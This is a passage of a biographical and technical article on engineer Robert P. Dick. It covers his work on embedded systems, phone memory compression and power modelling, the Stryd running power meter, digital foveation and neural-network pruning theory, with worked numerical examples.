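# Robert P. Dick: career and research

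## Training at Princeton and the first faculty post at Northwestern, to 2008

Robert P. Dick is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan. He studies embedded systems, the computers inside devices such as phones, sensors and cars, and much of his work aims to reduce their energy use. He also co-founded Stryd, which makes wearable electronics for athletes, and served as its chief executive, according to *Robert Dick*, a profile from the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering. From about 2018, his research also covered neural networks and how they learn. The bibliographic database page *Robert P. Dick* lists at least 167 papers between 1997 and 2025.

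### Embedded systems, energy and neural networks

Embedded computers have limits that desktop computers mostly don't. A battery holds limited energy, a small case sheds heat slowly, and a few cents of extra memory per unit adds up when a company sells millions. The software often has to meet deadlines too. A brake controller fails if it produces the right answer too late. These requirements conflict. A faster processor meets deadlines more easily but costs more and drains the battery sooner, so engineers have to choose a compromise before manufacturing begins.

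A large share of a chip's energy goes into switching. Each time a circuit changes between 0 and 1 it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the power this takes, the dynamic power, is roughly

P ≈ C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Suppose an engineer cuts voltage and frequency both by 20%. Power falls to 0.8² × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51% of what it was. Each operation now takes 1.25 times as long, so the energy per operation is 0.512 × 1.25 = 0.64, or 64%. Cutting the frequency alone would leave the energy per operation unchanged. The saving comes from the voltage, but a lower voltage makes circuits switch more slowly, so the two usually have to come down together. This is why it pays to work out how slowly a chip can run and still finish on time. A survey from Princeton, *Low power distributed embedded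 systems*, describes adjusting the voltage during operation as a powerful way to cut power.

Dick's later papers concern neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using data. As the network processes examples, a number called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset.

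### From Clarkson to Northwestern

Dick earned a bachelor's degree from Clarkson University in New York State, in 1996 according to MICDE or 1994 according to a University of Michigan promotion document. By 1997 he was publishing from Princeton University on a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, which fits either date.

Dick was a visiting researcher at NEC Labs America, a research arm of the Japanese electronics company NEC, in 1999. He received his doctorate from Princeton in 2002 and spent part of that year as a visiting professor in the electronic engineering department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2003 he joined the faculty of Northwestern University, near Chicago, as an assistant professor. He was promoted to associate professor in 2008, his last year there.

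Dick's doctoral adviser was very likely Niraj K. Jha, a Princeton engineer. Jha co-authored the paper that set out Dick's main doctoral method. The two also stayed in professional contact, as Dick's *Acknowledgment of support* lists a later grant from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, with Jha as principal investigator. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but not a formal record of supervision.

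### The dissertation

Dick dates his dissertation, *Multiobjective Synthesis of Low-Power Real-Time Distributed Embedded Systems*, to November 2002 in *Assigned articles*, a reading list for one of his courses. Synthesis is the automatic choice of the hardware and of which part runs each task, and when. In a distributed system several processors share the work, and in a real-time system the work has deadlines. "Multiobjective" means that the program pursues several goals at once, here mainly a low price and low power consumption.

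The method goes back to *MOGAC*, a paper and program from five years earlier (Dick and Jha, 1997). Dick and Jha complained that trying out designs by hand takes so long that engineers typically settle on a cautious one after little experimentation, making the product more expensive than necessary.

The program takes as input a description of the job and a catalogue of parts. The description is a set of task graphs, diagrams in which each point is a task and each arrow shows how much data one task must pass to the next. In a digital camera, for example, one task might read the sensor, the next compress the picture and a third store it. Each graph has a period, the interval at which it repeats, and its final tasks have deadlines. For each processor, the catalogue lists the price, the power drawn when idle, and the longest time and average power each task needs on that processor. It also lists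 prices, speeds and power figures for communication links, and includes custom chips that can run several tasks at once.

From this the program has to do four things:

- **Allocation:** decide how many of each processor and link to buy.
- **Assignment:** give each task a processor and each transfer of data a link.
- **Scheduling:** fix the time at which each task and transfer happens.
- **Evaluation:** compute the price, speed and power consumption of the result.

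Both the scheduling problem and the combined allocation and assignment problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Exact methods existed in 1997 but worked only for small systems. Simpler rules of thumb handled larger systems but tended to get stuck at a design that no single small change would improve, even when a much better one existed.

MOGAC instead uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a pool of about 400 candidate designs and breeds new ones from them. To start, the program picks processors at random until every task has at least one that can run it. Many designs in the first generation or two miss their deadlines. Random changes then add or remove parts and reassign tasks, and crossover combines pieces of two designs. MOGAC divides the pool into clusters of designs with the same parts list. Designs within a cluster exchange task assignments,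 while whole parts lists cross over only between clusters, so that no design ends up with a task assigned to a processor it lacks.

MOGAC is multiobjective in how it chooses which designs survive. Most earlier programs added price, power and other measures into one weighted score. For example, one imaginary design might cost $100 and use 2 watts, while another costs $150 and uses 1 watt. If a watt counts as $40, the first has the better (lower) score, 180 against 190; at $60, the second does, 210 against 220. The designer would have to choose the weight in advance, and Dick and Jha argued that nobody can know the right one before seeing the possible designs. MOGAC therefore compares designs without weights. A third design at $160 and 1.5 watts will tend to drop out, because the second is cheaper and uses less power. The first two both stay, because the first is cheaper but the second uses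 less power.

Task graphs that repeat at different intervals also complicate scheduling. If one repeats every 12 time units and another every 13, the combined pattern recurs only every 156 units, and the program must schedule 13 copies of the first and 12 of the second. Running the second graph every 12 units as well shortens the pattern to 12 units, with one copy of each graph. The finished device then does a little unnecessary work, so the designer limits how far the program may shorten the intervals.

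At the end of a run, MOGAC presents every valid design it found that no other design beats on all counts. The designer then chooses among them, from cheap designs that use a lot of power to expensive ones that use little. Dick and Jha reported better designs and shorter running times than earlier programs achieved on their test problems. Like any genetic algorithm, MOGAC can't guarantee that it has found the best possible designs or measure how far its results fall short of them. Later papers extended the approach to wireless client-server systems (2004) and to chips whose circuits can be rearranged during use (2007).

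### Test problems for other researchers

To show that a scheduling program beat earlier ones, researchers needed to run them on the same problems, but in the 1990s the field had no common set. Researchers generated random task graphs with private code and seldom described it well enough for others to reproduce the graphs. Dick, Rhodes and Wolf offered a generator to solve this problem in their 1998 paper *TGFF* ("Task Graphs for Free"). Dick used the generator in his doctoral research on MOGAC.

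TGFF begins with a single task and grows the graph at random, each time either attaching several new tasks to an existing one or adding one new task that depends on several existing ones. It sets each deadline by multiplying the number of steps from the start by an average running time and a slack factor. A final task three steps from the start, with a 10-millisecond average and a factor of 1.5, gets a deadline of 45 milliseconds. TGFF also generates the catalogue of parts, and the user can correlate properties, for instance so that cheaper links tend to take longer to set up.

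The generator is useful because the same settings produce the same problems on nearly any computer, so one line in a paper is enough for others to recreate a family of 50 test graphs. This does not establish that random graphs resemble the software in real products. Researchers have nonetheless used the generator. The *TGFF* entry in the MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical research data, lists 14 works that cite it, including papers on real-time scheduling and on communication networks inside chips. The true number is probably higher, since the catalogue omits much engineering research.

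### Memory compression with NEC

Synthesis involves choosing hardware before it is built, but the most visible project of Dick's Northwestern years started with existing phone hardware. NEC wanted to keep using this hardware, even though new applications needed more memory than it had.

According to Northwestern's press release, *Researchers double cell phone memory through software alone* (2007), the idea of having the operating system compress the contents of memory arose at NEC Labs in early 2004. Lei Yang, Dick's first doctoral student, worked on the problem there as a summer intern that year and led the design of the system, CRAMES (compressed RAM for embedded systems). Besides Yang and Dick, the team consisted of Haris Lekatsas and Srimat Chakradhar of NEC Labs. All four contributed to the technical work, according to the release, but Dick credited Yang with the design and spoke of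 a "heroic design effort". Dick supervised and collaborated on the project, and he also lists NEC Labs funding for operating-system research on which he was the sole principal investigator.

*RAM for Free*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article by the four developers, explains the mechanism. RAM is the working memory that holds running programs and their data. The team tested the method on a handheld organiser running Linux, which already had a routine for moving rarely used data from RAM to a disk. They changed the routine to compress the data and store it in another part of RAM instead. The operating system does this only when applications need more memory than the device has, so a program that fits without compression loses no speed. When an application needs compressed data, the operating system pauses the application, expands the data into normal memory and lets the application continue. The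 applications themselves need no changes.

Engineers had long assumed that this would be too slow without special chips and that the extra computation would drain the battery. The first version, which used a fast general-purpose compression algorithm from the 1990s called LZO, partly confirmed this. Programs took almost 10% longer on average and nearly 30% longer in the worst case. Without compression, though, the same programs generally crashed or became intolerably slow on the same reduced memory.

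The team then designed a faster algorithm for the kind of data found in RAM. Many of the 32-bit words in RAM are mostly zeros because they store small numbers. The algorithm shrinks a word whose first three bytes are zero to 12 bits. It also keeps a small dictionary of recent words, and an exact repeat takes only 6 bits. The decompression program rebuilds this dictionary from the compressed data, so it doesn't have to be stored. The method does badly on data without these patterns, such as image files. On RAM it saved about 60% of the space, and with that much memory removed from the device, programs ran 0.2% slower on average and 9.2% slower at worst.

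In the product, applications sometimes ended while their data was still in the compressed part, and unused data accumulated because the system did not record which program owned it. Fixing this required modifying the operating system, although the team had hoped to build a self-contained add-on. NEC's engineers in Japan also ran out of time to test the new algorithm fully before the phone shipped, so they installed the older Lempel-Ziv code, from the same family as LZO. The 0.2% figure is therefore a laboratory result. The 10% average from the first version is a better guide to the phones on sale, though it was measured on a different device.

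It seems well established that NEC sold phones with CRAMES. Both the press release and the IEEE Spectrum article name the model, the FOMA N904i, and two of the article's four authors worked with NEC Labs, one of them as a department head. *Software Alone Doubles Cellphone Memory*, a short item by Mirsky for Scientific American, also reported that phones with the technology were on sale in Japan, and Dick's *Example projects for EECS 598* later repeated that NEC used it. These accounts all seem to go back to the developers and their employers, so they are better evidence that the phones were sold than of how well the compression worked for customers. The press release, dated 27 September 2007, says the phone was in shops that summer, while the 2008 article gives a September release. The press release is probably more reliable on this point because it was written within weeks of the event.

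The group applied the idea to other kinds of storage. One project compressed files selectively according to circumstances and, by Dick's account, improved performance by 67% over compressing all files the same way. Another was for tiny computers, such as those in kitchen appliances, with as little as 4 kilobytes of RAM.

### Heat, and the person holding the device

Nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat, which in turn increases the power it uses. Chips use dynamic power for switching, but they also lose power to leakage, a current that flows even through idle circuits and grows as the chip warms. A design with low estimated power can still run hot in one corner, leak more there and wear out early, so the location of the heat matters as well as the total power.

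Dick's group brought temperature into the kind of design decisions that MOGAC had based on price and power. TAPHS (2006) combined the choice of a chip's circuits and their physical layout in one temperature-aware process. ISAC (2007) calculated temperatures, using more detail in space and time where they change sharply. Other papers in 2007 and 2008 covered chips stacked in layers, where heat from the middle has farther to travel to escape, and the scheduling of tasks so that no processor overheats. Grants from the NSF and the Semiconductor Research Corporation supported this research. Dick shared the corporation's funding with Li Shang of Queen's University in Canada and Hai Zhou.

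At Northwestern, Dick also studied how to save power by taking the user into account. By the formula above, running a processor more slowly at a lower voltage saves a good deal of energy, but the slowest acceptable speed depends on the user. From 2006, he co-wrote papers on adjusting a processor's frequency according to users' reactions, including physiological ones. He shared a related NSF grant with Peter Dinda and Gokhan Memik. He and Dinda also taught a course on real-time systems and worked on a sensor circuit for monitoring buildings and bridges. The circuit cut power use 250-fold by staying in a very low-power state until something happened. Dick later worked on smartphone power models at Michigan.

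### Awards and the CAREER grant

Dick won his department's Best Teacher award in 2004. According to MICDE, his technology won a Computerworld Horizon Award in 2007. MICDE doesn't say which technology, but it was presumably the memory compression. Also that year, one of his papers appeared in a collection of 30 from the previous ten years of DATE, a European conference on chip design and testing.

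The NSF also gave him a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, to study the analysis, design and synthesis of fast, low-power, real-time embedded systems. This continued his dissertation research on a larger scale. According to an NSF abstract that very probably describes the same project, the project would produce software to design such systems automatically, improve power management for a widely used embedded operating system, and make the code public. The project was to be linked to Northwestern's courses on embedded and real-time systems, but by August 2009 the University of Michigan held the grant.

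## Phones, sensors and a running power meter at Michigan, from 2009

Dick joined the University of Michigan as an associate professor in 2009 and received tenure in 2011. The University Record's *Regents approve faculty promotions* lists his promotion to full professor of electrical engineering and computer science, which the Board of Regents approved on 16 May 2024. His projects in between ranged from phone batteries to running shoes. According to MICDE, he especially likes projects in which a deep understanding of one application leads to an idea with wider uses.

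### Estimating a phone's power use

In 2010, neither phone owners nor most application developers could easily tell how much of a phone's power went to the screen, the processor or the radios. *Accurate Online Power Estimation and Automatic Battery Behavior Based Power Model Generation* (Zhang, Tiwana and colleagues, 2010) introduced two programs to address this. PowerBooter builds a power model, a formula that estimates consumption from the activity of each part. PowerTutor uses the model to show consumption while the phone runs. The university's 2024 promotion document places this paper in Dick's most influential line of work. He was one of seven authors, and the paper doesn't specify what each contributed. Another author, Lei Yang of Google, is very probably the former student who designed the memory compression system at Northwestern.

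The model adds up separate estimates for the processor, screen, GPS, Wi-Fi, cellular radio and audio, plus a constant for the phone's minimum consumption. Adding the estimates works only if each part's power use hardly depends on what the others are doing. The team checked this by combining extreme settings, such as a bright screen with an idle processor, and found an error of at most 6.27%.

Suppose someone follows a map while walking. The example below uses invented settings but the team's own coefficients for the HTC Dream, an early Android phone.

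| Part and setting | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Processor at its higher speed, 40% busy | 121 + 40 × 4.34 | 295 mW |
| Screen at brightness 150 out of 255 | 150 × 2.40 | 360 mW |
| GPS active | fixed | 430 mW |
| 3G radio on a dedicated channel | fixed | 570 mW |
| Total above the phone's minimum | | 1,655 mW |

Dimming the screen to 50 would save 240 mW, roughly a seventh of this total.

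The radios are harder to model because they keep drawing power after they finish sending. On the network the team tested, the 3G radio stayed at 570 mW for four seconds after the last data, then spent six seconds on a slower shared channel at 401 mW before going idle at 10 mW. Those ten seconds used about 4.7 joules (4 × 0.570 + 6 × 0.401), even if the application sent only one short message over the dedicated channel. An application that sends such a message every 20 seconds uses that energy each time, but would use it only once if it sent the messages together.

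Pathak, Hu and colleagues (2011), in *Fine-Grained Power Modeling for Smartphones Using System Call Tracing*, objected that models based on how busy each part is miss some of a phone's power behaviour, such as delayed changes in power use. This applies only partly to the Michigan model, because its radio estimates account for such delays but its processor estimate depends only on current speed and load.

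To find the coefficients, the team first measured the phone's power use with a laboratory meter that took 5,000 samples a second. They ran test programs that varied one part at a time, for example by raising the processor's load gradually from 0 to 100% with the screen and radios off. They then used regression to fit the coefficients to the measurements. To test the GPS, they weakened the satellite signals with a metal hemisphere they called a "Faraday Wok", and found that signal strength made little difference to power use.

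A model for one type of phone doesn't work well for another. The HTC Dream and HTC Magic had the same screen specifications, yet their screen coefficients differed by 28%, and their coefficients for the cellular radio in its most active state differed by 62%. Phones of the same type varied by less than 10%, though the team had only two Dreams and four Magics. Building a model for each new type with a meter took time and equipment.

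PowerBooter replaces the meter with the battery voltage sensor that most phones already had. A lithium-ion battery's voltage falls as it empties, so a voltage reading shows roughly how much of its energy is gone. The program holds the phone in one state, usually for 15 minutes, and computes the average power:

P = E × (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here E is the energy in a full battery, and D₁ and D₂ are the fractions used by the start time t₁ and the end time t₂. In an invented example, a battery holds 4 watt-hours. With the screen off, the fraction used rises from 30% to 32% in 15 minutes. That is 0.08 watt-hours, or an average of 320 mW. With the screen at full brightness and nothing else changed, the fraction rises from 32% to 38% in the next 15 minutes, an average of 960 mW. The screen accounts for the difference of 640 mW, or about 2.5 mW per brightness step.

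The relationship between voltage and energy is not linear and varies between batteries, so the program first drains each battery from full to empty at a constant current and records the curve. Voltage also sags when the phone draws a heavy current, so the program switches every part to low power before taking a reading. Old batteries hold less energy than their labels state, so the user has to supply a known power figure. Without it, the program can compare the parts' power consumption but can't give it in milliwatts.

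The team tested the meter-based model on six popular applications, including YouTube and Google Maps. Over one-second intervals, its average error ranged from 2.7% to 9.9%, depending on the application. The headline figures from Zhang and colleagues, an average error of 0.8% and a maximum of 2.5%, are for ten-second intervals. The 0.8% probably understates the error. It matches the signed mean of the six applications' long-run errors, in which overestimates cancel underestimates. Without the signs, the mean is just under 2%.

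The battery-based model, which can be built without laboratory equipment, came within 4.1% of measured values over ten-second intervals, but a single quick run can be less accurate. With 15 minutes per state, the procedure takes 6.5 hours, so an owner could leave it running overnight. For the screen, the team needed 45 minutes per state to get errors below 10% in more than 92% of trials.

More than 6,000 people had used PowerTutor by the time the paper appeared. The University of Michigan lists the power-modelling software under its open-source programme and names Dick as one of seven inventors.

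### Sensor networks for scientists

Dick had worked on a similar problem of access in his first year at Michigan. A wireless sensor network consists of many small computers that measure things like temperature or vibration and send the readings by radio to a base station. Biologists and geologists have uses for such networks but usually need a specialist to program them. In *Archetype-Based Design* (2009), Bai, Dick and Dinda proposed a handful of small programming languages, each for one type of application. They compared 23 applications on eight properties that affect programming, such as whether the sensors move, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the applications into seven types.

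They then built a language called WASP for the most common type, in which identical, stationary sensors take readings at regular intervals. The user describes what each sensor should measure and, separately, what the network should collect. WASP keeps earlier readings in a numbered list, with the newest at 0. In TinySQL, an existing language modelled on database queries, users had to set up storage for old readings and then combine two tables, which novices found very difficult.

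The team tested five languages on 28 novices. Each participant used one language and had 40 minutes for each of two tasks. In the hardest task, the program had to report sensors whose temperature exceeded 1.1 times its maximum over the previous ten seconds. Two of the four WASP users succeeded, and no TinySQL users did. The abstract gives an overall success rate of 80.6% for WASP and 30.6% for the other languages, but the results section gives 66.7% for WASP. The higher figure presumably includes a revised version, WASP2. With so few people per language, the statistical tests showed a higher success rate for WASP only against the two weakest alternatives. The study is therefore stronger evidence that novices struggle with general-purpose sensor languages than that WASP is the best replacement.

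### The Mason test

Dick also worked on the security of wireless networks with no central operator, in which devices such as phones communicate directly. These networks often depend on most participants being honest. In a Sybil attack, one device poses as many devices to gain a false majority. *The Mason Test*, a 2015 paper by Liu, Bild, Dick and two others, describes a defence that runs on ordinary Wi-Fi hardware.

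Each participant broadcasts in turn while the others record the strength of the signal. Signals fade differently along different paths, so devices in different places produce different patterns. A cheating device can change its transmission power, but this shifts every listener's reading by the same number of decibels. Suppose three listeners record identity X at −50, −62 and −71, and identity Y at −55, −67 and −76. Every listener's two readings differ by 5 decibels, so X and Y are very likely the same device. Identity Z, at −58, −60 and −80, is probably somewhere else.

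Earlier versions of this method needed trustworthy listeners, such as a company's own access points. Liu and colleagues allowed for listeners who lie. A liar can easily make two fake identities look separate by reporting random numbers, but making two honest devices look like one is much harder, because the liar has to match a gap that the testing device has measured and kept secret. The test therefore tries different groups of listeners and compares the results. One version accepts the result that exposes the most fakes, which limits how many can go undetected. Another looks for results on which the supposedly honest devices agree, and works better when honest devices clearly outnumber the attacker's physical ones.

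An attacker could also move between broadcasts to produce a new pattern for each false identity. To prevent this, the test requests about 14 broadcasts from each identity in random order and rejects any identity whose signal varies too much.

The team tried the test with eleven participants and an attacker posing as up to 160 devices. In one office, it caught 99.6% of the fakes and accepted 96.5% of the honest devices. In a cold courtyard, where people kept moving to stay warm, it caught 95.9% of the fakes but rejected nearly two in five honest devices. That may be tolerable, since a rejected phone can try again once its owner stands still. The team had too few phones to test attackers who lie about their readings, so it tested that part of the defence in simulations. The test assumes that attackers lack special equipment, such as antennas that can steer a signal precisely.

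### Stryd

Dick also spent part of these years on Stryd, a company in Boulder, Colorado, that makes a power meter for runners. Several founders launched it in 2012, according to BizWest's *Boulder sports-tech startup Stryds toward growth*. One of Dick's co-founders was Li Shang, very probably the engineer with whom he had shared research funding at Northwestern. Stryd first offered its device to the public in March 2015 through a Kickstarter campaign. The campaign passed its $50,000 goal in about four hours, according to BizWest's *Stryd launches power meter for runners via Kickstarter* (2015), and eventually raised $253,000.

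The idea came from cycling, according to Stryd. A cycling power meter measures how far a metal part, such as a crank arm, bends under load. The amount of bend gives the force, and force times speed gives power. Cyclists value power readings because heart rate reacts slowly and can change with something as minor as a beer the night before.

A running power meter can't measure force at a crank, as a cycling one can. Lindsey (2015) explained in *The Science Behind Stryd, the World's First Running Power Meter* that the early device relied mostly on accelerometers, sensors that record changes in speed along several axes. Allen Lim, an adviser to the company, called it "a bounce meter". The device did not measure force directly. Its software used the runner's forward and vertical movements to estimate power in watts.

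A change in running form, such as less bounce, could quickly change the power reading, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Lifting a 70-kilogram runner by 8 centimetres takes about 55 joules, or about 155 watts at 170 steps a minute. A rise of 6 centimetres would need about 117 watts. This is not Stryd's formula, and it ignores the energy that tendons store and return.

In 2015 the company still didn't know how runners would best use the power reading. Shang told Lindsey that its "fundamental challenge right now is lack of knowledge", and the software needed to handle hills and headwinds better. Early prototypes clipped to the runner's shorts, and the first product, Pioneer, went on a chest strap. In August 2016 the company moved the sensors to a small pod on the shoe, as DC Rainmaker's *Hands-on* (2016) reported. The new version also estimated the springiness of the runner's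 legs, which is closely related to running efficiency. The company added wind sensing in 2019.

Some critics have argued that the device isn't a power meter. DC Rainmaker's *Testing In The Wind Tunnel with Stryd’s New Running Power Meter* (2019) rejects this, arguing that every power meter combines hardware with software. That is a fair reply, but an estimate from movement depends more on the software's assumptions than a direct measurement of force does.

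In September 2016, BizWest identified Dick as Stryd's co-founder and chief executive and reported that he split his time between Boulder and Ann Arbor, where the university is. Stryd had eight people and had just won €100,000 in a sports innovation contest in Rio de Janeiro. Dick joked that the company could now "consider paying the management team". These accounts establish his role in running the company, but not which parts of the device he designed.

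His dates as chief executive are uncertain. The Org, a website that collects staff profiles, gives June 2016 to January 2018. BizWest's article fits this period, but the profile is a weak source that wrongly lists Dick as an associate professor at Northwestern from 2003.

### Teaching and the 2024 promotion

The promotion document credits Dick with creating an embedded systems area at Michigan. By 2024, 12 of his doctoral students had graduated and he was advising five more. He taught EECS 507, which prepares graduate and advanced undergraduate students for research in embedded systems. According to the University of Michigan's *EECS 507* page, the first half of the course covers the basics, many of them subjects of his own research, such as scheduling, temperature-aware design and security. The second half covers one research topic, which changes each time. The first was machine learning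 in the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that exchange data. Students who take the four-credit version also do an original research project.

The document presents Dick as an embedded systems researcher. Its five selected publications include none of his neural network papers with the physicist Hidenori Tanaka. This is good evidence of what his reputation at the university was based on in 2024, but weaker evidence of his interests at the time, because a promotion case covers a whole career and older papers have had more time to become influential.

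## From low-power cameras to neural network theory, 2018 to 2021

Dick came to neural networks through battery-powered cameras. A camera that reads licence plates uses energy on every pixel it transmits and analyses, even though the plate fills only a small part of the picture. *Digital Foveation* (Lubana and Dick, 2018) proposed a way to handle far fewer pixels. Its first author, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, became Dick's main collaborator on neural networks.

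### Reading only part of the picture

The name refers to the fovea, the small area of the retina that sees fine detail. The rest of the retina gives a coarse view, which guides the eye towards whatever deserves a closer look. Lubana and Dick (2021), in *Digital Foveation for Machine Vision*, a patent application, describe an electronic version that works in rounds:

1. The sensor captures a full frame but transmits only a coarse version, either by skipping rows and columns or by averaging blocks of neighbouring pixels.
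2. A program analyses the coarse image. If its confidence score is high enough, it gives its answer and stops.
3. Otherwise the program selects the region that matters and sends the coordinates back to the sensor.
4. The sensor still holds the original frame, so it transmits that region in more detail without taking a second picture. The program then repeats the analysis.

Suppose a sensor has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, about 2.07 million. Keeping every fourth row and column leaves 480 × 270, or 129,600 pixels. If the plate then needs a detailed 400 × 200 region, that adds 80,000. The two rounds together transmit 209,600 pixels, about a tenth of the full picture.

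In a licence plate reader, the method cut the system's energy consumption by 81.3% and reduced accuracy by at most 0.65%. Most of the energy is probably saved after the image leaves the sensor, because processing and analysing it can take 90 to 95% of the total. Many sensors can already skip rows and transmit a chosen rectangle, so the method needs no new hardware. Semiconductor Engineering's *Modeling computer vision on human vision* describes the method as a change to the camera's firmware, its built-in control software. Dick expected the method to make "things that were infeasible before, practical".

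Licence plates are a favourable test because they take up a similar number of pixels in each picture, so one coarse resolution works for all of them. Faces vary much more in size, and a resolution that is fine for a nearby face can hide a distant one, so the program has to estimate the object's size first and adjust the resolution. The energy figure also comes from the inventors and covers a single application. Other researchers have since explored digital foveation for whole scenes. *Efficient Semantic Understanding from Digital Foveation* (2026) reports that a program can identify much of a scene from a few detailed regions, with substantially less computation than the full image requires.

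The patent application also covers a method for using a neural network to select the important pixels. The method connects an autoencoder, which learns a compact description of the image, to a network that performs a task such as classification, and trains the two together. The joint training pushes the autoencoder to keep only the information needed for the task. If all the weights that connect a pixel to the first layer are small, the camera can discard that pixel. In one test, the method cut the amount of data by 77% and lost less than 0.32% in accuracy. *Machine Foveation* very probably presents the same method. The method treats a large weight as a sign of importance, as does the simplest kind of pruning.

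Some earlier designs ran a network inside the sensor and saved energy by leaving out the image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a normal picture. But developers usually train networks on normal pictures, and a standard vehicle detector lost 60% of its accuracy on raw readings. Lubana and Dick made raw readings resemble normal pictures by adding two operations that need little computation: adjusting brightness and averaging neighbouring pixels. These improved accuracy by 25 to 60%, and the system still used 30% less energy than a conventional one.

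A 2020 workshop paper by Simpson, Lubana, Liu and Dick applied a similar idea to video. Its method, scene caching, reduces transmission by storing video data and tracking what changes. Dick's *EECS 507 References* lists the paper among research papers that began in courses like his, and says the method works better than H.264, a common video format, in some cases.

### Why pruning came next

A camera can save energy by giving its neural network fewer pixels or by using a smaller network. Pruning makes the network smaller. Removing single weights leaves scattered gaps, which save ordinary processors little work. Lubana and Dick concentrated on removing whole filters, which saves work on any processor. A filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern in an image.

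Engineers first pruned networks after training, which saves energy only when the finished network runs. By 2020, some researchers were pruning at the very start of training or soon after, to save energy during training as well. They still chose what to remove using rules that engineers had designed for trained networks, meant to preserve the network's outputs or its loss. These rules worked surprisingly well, even though preserving either seems pointless when the network has barely learned anything. Lubana and Dick set out to explain why in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning* (2020), which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2021.

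### Training as continuous motion

For each weight, training computes a gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. Gradient flow is the idealised case in which the steps become infinitely small, so that the weights move smoothly:

dθ/dt = −g

Here θ is a weight, g is its gradient, and t is the training time. The loss L then falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients.

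The simplest pruning rule removes the smallest weights, scoring each by its square, θ². Another common rule estimates how much the removal of a weight would change the loss. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −θ, so the loss changes by roughly −θ × g. The score is the size of that product, ignoring its sign. The two rules can disagree completely, as two imaginary weights show:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
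|---|---|---|
| Value (θ) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient (g) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Score by size (θ²) | 4 | 0.01 |
| Score by effect on loss (size of θ × g) | 0.02 | 0.1 |

A rule based on size removes B, while one based on the loss removes A. By this estimate, removing B would lower the loss by 0.1, but the loss rule keeps B because it is designed to leave the loss unchanged. The estimate assumes the slope stays the same all the way to zero, a bigger assumption for A because A has to move twenty times as far.

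Under gradient flow, the loss score reflects how fast a weight's size is changing, while the other score measures the size itself. By the chain rule, θ² changes at the rate 2θ × dθ/dt, which equals −2θg, so the loss score is half the speed at which the squared weight is changing. At the instant considered, A's square is 4 and is falling at a rate of 0.04 per unit of time, while B's is only 0.01 but is falling at a rate of 0.2.

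This is a reason to use the loss rule early in training. The rule removes the weights that are changing least, so the remaining network develops much as the full one would have.

The argument for keeping large weights is less direct. Lubana and Dick showed that, under gradient flow, the squared distance the weights have travelled can't exceed the training time multiplied by the fall in loss. For example, if a network has a single weight θ that starts at 0 and a loss of ½(θ − 3)², after one unit of time the weight reaches about 1.90 and the loss falls from 4.5 to 0.61. The squared distance is 3.60, just within the limit of 3.89. So if the weights have moved far in a given time, the loss must have fallen a lot. Networks start with weights close to zero, so the largest weights are mostly those that have moved furthest. In tests, weight size and distance moved had a correlation of 0.994.

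That is a good reason to expect a network that keeps its large weights to learn faster, but it isn't a proof, because the limit applies to all the weights together and doesn't show how much any single weight contributed. The case for this rule therefore depends more on the experiments.

### What the pruning experiments found

Lubana and Dick tested three standard image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories. They started from random weights and alternated one pass through the training data with one round of pruning, for 1, 5 or 25 rounds. They removed 50% to 75% of the filters, depending on the network and the dataset.

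Pruning by size gave higher accuracy than pruning by effect on the loss in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Many of the gaps were below one percentage point, so no single comparison is very informative, but the consistency is convincing. Networks pruned by size also learned faster, as the theory predicts.

The theory also led to a new rule, which multiplies a weight's size by its effect on the loss. In the example above, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.01, so the new rule removes B. It beat the plain loss rule in all 18 comparisons and the size rule in 14.

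The analysis was most useful for a third method, GraSP, which Wang, Zhang and Grosse had proposed in 2020 for pruning early in training. GraSP removes weights whose absence makes the gradient larger, because a larger gradient should let the pruned network learn faster. Lubana and Dick found that GraSP's score is related to the acceleration of the squared weights, while the other two methods' scores relate to their size and speed. They also found that the gradient can grow simply because the network has become much worse, and that GraSP's score correlated strongly with increases in the loss. Early in training, GraSP removed many filters from the first layers, on which all later layers depend.

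They proposed keeping the gradient about the same instead. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-56 network after 25 rounds of pruning, which removed 60% of its filters for CIFAR-10 and 50% for CIFAR-100.

| Pruning rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 93.1% | 71.0% |
| Size | 91.95% | 68.75% |
| Effect on loss | 91.47% | 67.74% |
| Size × effect on loss | 92.17% | 68.62% |
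| GraSP | 10.00% | 1.00% |
| GraSP with softened outputs | 86.23% | 57.55% |
| Keeping the gradient the same | 91.63% | 68.02% |

GraSP's scores of 10% and 1% are no better than random guessing. Its inventors had already suggested softening the network's outputs during the calculation, which helped but left a large loss of accuracy. With a single round of pruning, the original GraSP did almost as well as the other rules, so the loss depends on pruning a network that has already begun to learn.

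The same mathematics explains a popular shortcut, in which engineers train a network until the list of its smallest filters stops changing and then prune those filters. A weight that is small and hardly changing also has a small loss score, so pruning by size at that point has much the same effect as pruning by loss score.

These tests used fairly small networks and images, and real training takes finite steps. Lubana and Dick showed that the relationships hold approximately for ordinary training with small steps, and repeated some of the checks on a larger dataset. Energy savings had been the main result of the camera research but were by now mainly the motivation.

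### Hidenori Tanaka and the normalization paper

Lubana and Dick thanked Tanaka in their pruning paper for helpful discussions. He had also worked on the problem, and in 2020 he and three co-authors published a method for pruning networks without training data.

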